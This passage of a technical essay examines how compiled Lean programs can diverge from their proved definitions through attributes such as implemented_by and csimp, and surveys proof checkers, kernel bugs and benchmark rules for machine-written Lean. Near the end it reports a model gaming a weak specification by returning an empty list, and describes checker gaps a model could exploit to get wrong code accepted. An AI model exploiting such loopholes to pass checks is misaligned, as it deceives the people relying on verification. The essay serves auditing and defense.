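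Carneiro was more concerned about replacements. People can audit a compiler once, whatever programs it compiles, but that audit is not enough if any library can extend the compiler with `implemented_by`. But he did not consider `reduceBool` a mistake, and suggested that Mathlib might allow it in a clearly marked folder. Mac Malone also defended it for software verification, where it can prove facts about `partial` and `extern` functions that are otherwise very hard to reason about. Such proofs depend especially on replacements, because the compiled code is the only source of information about an opaque function's values.

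Meiburg believed mathematicians who reject `native_decide` object mainly to `implemented_by`, not to the size of the compiler. He found only a few functions with the attribute that he could reasonably expect to see in a theorem, including `List.attachWith` and `Nat.repr`. Others in the discussion had different reasons. Shreyas Srinivas had objected to the tactic in one project because proofs that used it did not pass `lean4checker`. Kevin Buzzard, who is formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, said he lost very little by banning it, because that proof is conceptual and needs no large calculations.

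The case for eventually trusting the tactic came up again in *Automated verification of native_decide* (GasStationManager, 2025), where Mirek Olšák argued that the kernel will never match the speed of compiled code, so it makes sense to prove things by running programs. He thought the problem of user-defined replacements could be solved, either by having `native_decide` track the unsafe functions it relied on or by making a safe version that ran only a trusted part of the compiler. Skrivan suggested a version that would reject `partial` functions and allow `implemented_by` only for selected functions, such as those for numbers and arrays.

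Restricting replacements in this way would block the bank program and most deliberate tricks. It would not have blocked the `foldl` mismatch, because that was in the kind of core array function such a list would include, or Irving's subtraction, because that involved no faulty replacement. The restriction would therefore address Carneiro's objection better than de Moura's. Henrik Böving gives a narrower defence of native evaluation, which he considers fine when someone writes a decision procedure and no third party can inject code into it. The Lean Language Reference similarly calls specific uses in honest tactics such as `bv_decide` generally trustworthy.

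The question is more pressing now that several AI systems produce proofs containing `native_decide`. GasStationManager considered most of these uses benign and wrote an agent that replaces them with ordinary proofs. It eventually succeeded on all the proofs tried, which were one system's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a few proofs from another. These mostly involved small calculations. Böving pointed out that the method would not help with certificates of hundreds of megabytes, because a proof that traced the whole computation would also overwhelm the kernel. Morrison wanted the owners of AI systems that produce such proofs to turn off `native_decide` by default.

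Olšák also hoped that someone would eventually verify the compiler. Böving replied that the developers did not want to repair proofs every time they changed it, and thought that separate, trustworthy engines for native computation were more realistic. De Moura had similarly proposed, in 2022, a much simpler compiler that would be feasible to verify. To be fast, such an engine would probably still need its own implementations of numbers and arrays, and someone would have to prove that they agree with the logical definitions.

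## How can one tell what a verified Lean program runs?

The objections to `native_decide` do not apply to the bank program, because the proof of `withdraw_le` does not depend on running compiled code. The theorem is true, but the program still prints 130 where the definition gives 70. Someone who receives the program and its proof can run several checks, but Lean's standard checks will all succeed.

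### What the proof checks examine

The Lean Language Reference describes four levels of checking and recommends a level based on how much one trusts the author. An honest author is trying to write a valid proof but may make mistakes, while a malicious one may exploit bugs or try to mislead the reader. The reference counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs as malicious.

At the first level, the user looks for blue double check marks beside the theorem in the editor. They mean that Lean could interpret the statement and that the kernel accepted a proof of it. At the second level, the user checks the axiom report, which also shows gaps and added axioms in the theorems the proof builds on.

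The third is `lean4checker`. When Lean builds a project, it saves each module's declarations in an `.olean` file. `lean4checker` reads these files and sends the declarations through the kernel again. This catches metaprograms that add a theorem without a kernel check, as well as bugs in how Lean keeps track of what the kernel has checked. With the option `--fresh`, the tool also rechecks the imported modules.

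The last level is `comparator`, which the reference recommends for high-risk cases such as proof competitions with large rewards. The user writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file. `comparator` builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the computer, and exports the result. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the proved statement matches the user's, then checks the proof with Lean's kernel, the independent kernel nanoda, or both. In the discussion Hanson started, Henrik Böving explained that `comparator` treats both the Lean source and the `.olean` files as malicious input. `lean4checker` loads `.olean` files into memory without validating their contents, so a malformed file can make the kernel malfunction.

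The bank program should pass at every level. All of these checks read declarations, and the term stored for `withdraw` is still `balance - amount`. The executable comes from C code that none of the checks reads or runs. A second kernel doesn't detect the difference, because it evaluates the same subtraction and correctly accepts the same theorem.

The reference also lists what one still has to assume after using `comparator`: that Lean's logic is sound, that `comparator` and its sandbox work, that no bug affects all the kernels at once, and that the trusted file states the intended theorem. The list omits the compiler and any replacements for the program's definitions, which is reasonable for a theorem because its truth doesn't depend on them. Someone who wants to run `withdraw` also has to assume that the compiler translates it correctly and that any replacement code behaves like the definition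 it replaces.

### A false theorem or a wrong program?

Proof checking can also fail, but with different consequences. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs within a week, either of which could make Lean accept a proof of `False`.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), a malicious metaprogram could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel. Such a metaprogram already had cruder ways of getting a bad proof accepted, and the bug did not affect `comparator`.

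Ramana Kumar discovered the second bug, which was more serious. It concerned nested inductive types, where a type appears inside another type in its own definition, as when a tree stores a list of subtrees. If the definition also had a phantom parameter, a type parameter that none of the data uses, the kernel could skip a type check. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) warns that an attacker could exploit this even against `comparator`. nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar demonstrated that one proof could exploit the Lean kernel's bug together with an unrelated one in nanoda, so running both kernels protected only those who had the latest version of nanoda.

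A kernel bug lets Lean accept a false theorem, whether or not anyone runs a program. A corrected kernel will reject the proof, and an independent kernel may already reject it. The theorem about the bank program, however, is true, and every correct kernel accepts its proof.

If a program violates its theorem on some input, one can usually find out which kind of fault is responsible by having the kernel evaluate the definition on that input:

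```
#eval withdraw 100 30                                 -- 130
example : withdraw 100 30 = 130 := by decide +kernel  -- error
example : withdraw 100 30 = 70 := by decide +kernel   -- accepted
```

The option `+kernel` makes the kernel do the whole evaluation. Here the definition gives 70, which satisfies `withdraw_le`, so the fault is in the compiled code. If the definition had also given 130, the theorem would have been false, and the kernel should not have accepted its proof.

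### What a text search misses

Searching the source code for `implemented_by`, `extern` and `csimp` is the obvious way to find replacements. This search finds the attribute in the bank program and is always worth doing, but it can miss replacements for several reasons.

The search has to include every dependency, because a caller such as `payAll` contains no attribute itself. It also has to include Lean's own library, which adds many harmless results, such as the one on `Nat.add`. A `csimp` theorem may be in a different file from the function it replaces. An `unsafe` expression inside an ordinary definition creates a replacement without naming any of the three attributes, and `extern` with `export` can connect two Lean functions through what looks like an ordinary call to C. Metaprograms can also install replacements. Some mismatches, such as the subtraction that lost its sign, involve no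 replacement.

The compiler's output is a better guide to what runs. Printing the intermediate representation of `payAll`, as Malone did for `foo`, should show a call to `withdrawImpl`, or an addition if the compiler has copied that function's body into `payAll`. The generated C files contain the same information, along with the names of the foreign functions the program calls.

This output is long, and it shows which code runs but not whether anyone has proved that the code agrees with the definition. After a `csimp` replacement, it contains the name of the new function but no reference to the theorem that allowed the change.

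### A proposal to list the replacements

In February 2025 Mario Carneiro suggested a command, in the style of `#print axioms`, that would list every `extern` and `implemented_by` replacement a computation used. He was replying to Meiburg's idea of barring such replacements from `native_decide`, and thought Meiburg needed a way to track them instead. Users could approve the replacements for natural numbers once and then check only the rest. Carneiro suggested the list for proofs by native evaluation, but it would be just as useful for an ordinary program.

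A month later Carneiro explained why this command could not be a separate tool that examines finished projects. `#print axioms` can work that way because a stored proof contains the names of the theorems it uses, but the compiler does not record which `csimp` theorems it applies.

Carneiro had run into this problem when he considered how to add a sound version of `native_decide` to lean4lean, his Lean kernel written in Lean. Even with a complete mathematical model of the compiler's intermediate representation, he would still have had to prove that the stored code agrees with the original definition, and that proof could depend on axioms that were no longer recorded.

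He proposed that the compiler keep track of the `csimp` theorems it applies during compilation and save them in a permanent internal definition. This would resemble Lean's `simp?` tactic, which simplifies a statement and then reports which lemmas it used.

That May, in the discussion where Carneiro posted his `lie_eq` example, Böving suggested the smaller change of having the axiom report print the computation that a native proof had run. Carneiro answered that his example would defeat this too, because the printed computation looks harmless. Since version 4.29, Lean has created separate axioms for native computations. These do much the same as Böving's suggestion and have the same weakness.

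It is unclear whether Lean itself now has a command like the one Carneiro described. A third-party tool, *LeanParanoia*, comes fairly close. It takes the name of a theorem, examines the definitions the theorem depends on, and reports anything suspicious. It has separate checks for `extern`, `implemented_by`, `csimp`, `unsafe` and `partial`, all on by default. It should flag `withdraw_le` because that theorem mentions `withdraw`. Users can name libraries to trust, such as Mathlib. Without such an exception, `Nat.add` alone would presumably make the tool report most theorems about numbers.

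However, LeanParanoia starts from a theorem, and a program may call functions that no theorem mentions, as with lean-zip's archive parser. Carneiro's objection probably still applies, since the tool cannot recover information that the compiler never saved. According to its documentation, the tool is new, should be used with caution, and "cannot guarantee complete soundness".

### Rules for machine-written Lean

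Researchers now have language models write Lean programs along with their proofs, and they use automatic checks to accept or reject the answers. A replacement does not help a model get a false theorem past the kernel, unless the rules allow `native_decide`. It could help a model get a wrong answer accepted if the same function has to pass both a proof and a test, because the proof would be about the definition while the test would run the replacement.

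*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, scores a model's code by running it on test cases and its proofs by checking them in Lean, where a proof with a placeholder such as `sorry` counts as wrong. The paper's description of these metrics includes no rule about replacements. If the tests run compiled code, they catch a replacement that returns a wrong value on a tested input, but half of the tasks have five or fewer tests of correct behaviour. It is unclear whether CLEVER, a similar benchmark of 161 problems, restricts the attributes.

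In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) have models write code and a proof from a formal specification, which they call vericoding. Of their 12,504 specifications, 7,141 are in Lean. The Lean prompt tells the model to avoid ways of bypassing verification and lists `sorry`, `admit`, `axiom`, `unsafe`, `Unchecked.cast` and `@[extern]`, but not `implemented_by`, `csimp` or `partial`. A script searches the answers for known kinds of cheating before Lean checks the proofs. It is unclear whether the script rejects anything that the prompt does not mention.

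GasStationManager wrote the checker *SafeVerify*, which several other projects use, including the official leaderboard of PutnamBench, a competition mathematics benchmark. It compares a submission with a target file that has some definitions and proofs missing. The submission must supply the missing parts, leave everything else unchanged, and use only the three standard axioms. SafeVerify rejects `unsafe` definitions, although an error let some through until Hanson reported it in January 2026. GasStationManager made the ban on `partial` functions optional at the same time, because tactic authors have good reasons to use them.

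SafeVerify does not check for `implemented_by` or `extern`. Its documentation says they are hard to detect in `.olean` files and suggests searching the source code for them and banning them there, which at least one website that uses SafeVerify does. Without that search, the bank program would pass, since `withdrawImpl` is an ordinary safe function. This gap matters a great deal for programs with correctness proofs, which GasStationManager originally wrote SafeVerify for, but not for mathematical proofs, which are now its main use.

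| | `unsafe` | `partial` | `extern` | `implemented_by` | `csimp` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean prompt of Bursuc and colleagues | Model told to avoid it | Not mentioned | Model told to avoid it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| *SafeVerify* | Rejected | Rejected if the user sets an option | Not checked | Not checked | Not mentioned |
| *LeanParanoia* | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |

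Less is known about the systems companies use to train models. Mistral AI, a French AI company, has a copy of *SafeVerify* with the same gap, but it is unclear whether the company uses it in training. In a May 2025 discussion with Miller and others, Jason Rute warned that a model trained by reinforcement learning to pass a check could find a loophole and learn to use it repeatedly. His example changed the meaning of `+` within a file, so that Lean accepted a theorem displayed as `1 + 0 = 0` and neither `lean4checker` nor the axiom report showed a problem. A training system that ignores replacements would have a similar loophole.

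None of these sources documents a model using `implemented_by`, `extern`, `unsafe` or `csimp` to pass a check. Bursuc and colleagues discuss several kinds of cheating, such as switching off the proof checker or weakening the specification, but not replacements. They inspected five randomly chosen successful answers for each language and task source, and found no cheating beyond what their script already catches. This is weak evidence that models never use replacements, because the sample was small and a check that ignores an attribute doesn't record its use.

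The models did take advantage of weak specifications. One task asked for a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. Its specification required the result to be sorted and to contain a number exactly when that number was in the input and occurred exactly once in the result. The empty list satisfies this specification for every input, so a model wrote a program that returns the empty list and proved it correct. The compiled program agrees with its definition here, so a search for replacements would not have revealed the problem, but the unit test that came with the task would have.

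### A practical audit

To audit a compiled Lean program, one can begin by listing its replacements, searching the source code of the project, its dependencies and the version of Lean in use for `implemented_by`, `extern`, `export`, `csimp`, `unsafe` and `partial`. LeanParanoia can check the main theorems for replacements that the search missed. The compiler's intermediate representation is also worth reading for the most important functions. The auditor can list replacements in Lean's own library separately, because many other people use and test them. They can still be wrong, as the faults in `Array.foldl` and string slicing show.

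The auditor then looks for evidence to justify each replacement. The best evidence is a `csimp` theorem. The auditor should run `#print axioms` directly on that theorem and check that it is not an unsafe definition. If the two functions agree only because of some fact about the machine, the author can supply a conditional proof like the one cmlsharp described, with the unproved assumption stated separately. The bank program fails at this step because no true assumption about the machine would make `withdraw` and `withdrawImpl` equal.

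No Lean proof can cover a C function, so the auditor has to test it. The `decide +kernel` method compares compiled and logical results on one input at a time. The best inputs to try are extremes, such as empty arrays, positions past the end, zero, and the largest machine integers.

If kernel evaluation is too slow or gets stuck, one can instead copy the definition under a new name without the attribute and compare the two compiled functions on many random inputs. This won't work if the definition has no executable code. It can also miss a fault in the compiler or runtime, since both versions use the same ones.

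A theorem can serve as a test too. Lean has a tactic called `plausible`, which Ye and colleagues use to test specifications. It generates inputs and looks for a counterexample to a statement:

```
example (balance amount : Nat) :
    withdraw balance amount ≤ balance := by plausible
```

The kernel has accepted a proof of this statement, so there should be no counterexample. But `plausible` runs compiled code, and `withdrawImpl` breaks the bound whenever the amount is greater than 0, so the tactic should find a counterexample almost at once. A counterexample to a proved theorem strongly suggests that the compiled code differs from the definition the proof is about.

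Fuzzing is most useful on the finished executable, especially for code that reads files from outside and for code without theorems. lean-zip's archive parser was both. Besides checking for memory errors, the fuzzer should compare results with a reference version or test whether they satisfy the theorems.

### Stating the trusted base

The audit should end with a written statement of what the program's users must still trust. *Crosscheck I* (Dall'Olio, 2026) gives a good but incomplete example. CrossCheck bounds the number of steps a program can take. An analysis tool produces a certificate containing the program and facts about its loops, and a checker written in Lean validates the certificate using only integer arithmetic. Dall'Olio proves that if the checker accepts a certificate, no execution of the program in it takes more steps than the stated bound. The project has 499 theorems, and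 those the paper cites use no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

The paper also lists what the theorems do not cover. It describes C programs in a small model of the language, and there is no proof that a real C function behaves as its description in the model does. Users have to assume, for example, that signed arithmetic never overflows and that no other code changes certain variables while the function runs. They also have to supply a cost for each instruction, and a bound on total cost limits running time only if those costs are valid for the processor. Dall'Olio also notes that Lean's compiler produces the executable checker and that an unverified parser reads the certificates.

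The soundness theorem describes the checker's definition. If the compiled code differed from that definition in a way that made it accept a bad certificate, the theorem would still be true, but the bound could be false.

The statement names the compiler and the parser but omits Lean's runtime and the replacements in its library. For instance, the checker's integer arithmetic depends on C functions. The paper gives the Lean version, 4.16.0, so an auditor can look up known faults. That version predates the fixes for string slicing and for the allocation overflow. It is unclear whether the checker could trigger either fault, but this is worth checking because the parser reads certificates that may come from an untrusted source.

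Dall'Olio also discloses that Claude wrote many of the Lean modules, including the one for the checker. The kernel checks the proofs in those modules but not whether the modules contain replacements, so the statement would be stronger if it listed any replacements or confirmed that there were none.

For a single important certificate, a user could avoid the compiled checker by writing the certificate as a Lean term and having the kernel evaluate the checker on it. This would be slower, but it may be practical because the checker only verifies the facts in a certificate and does not search for them.
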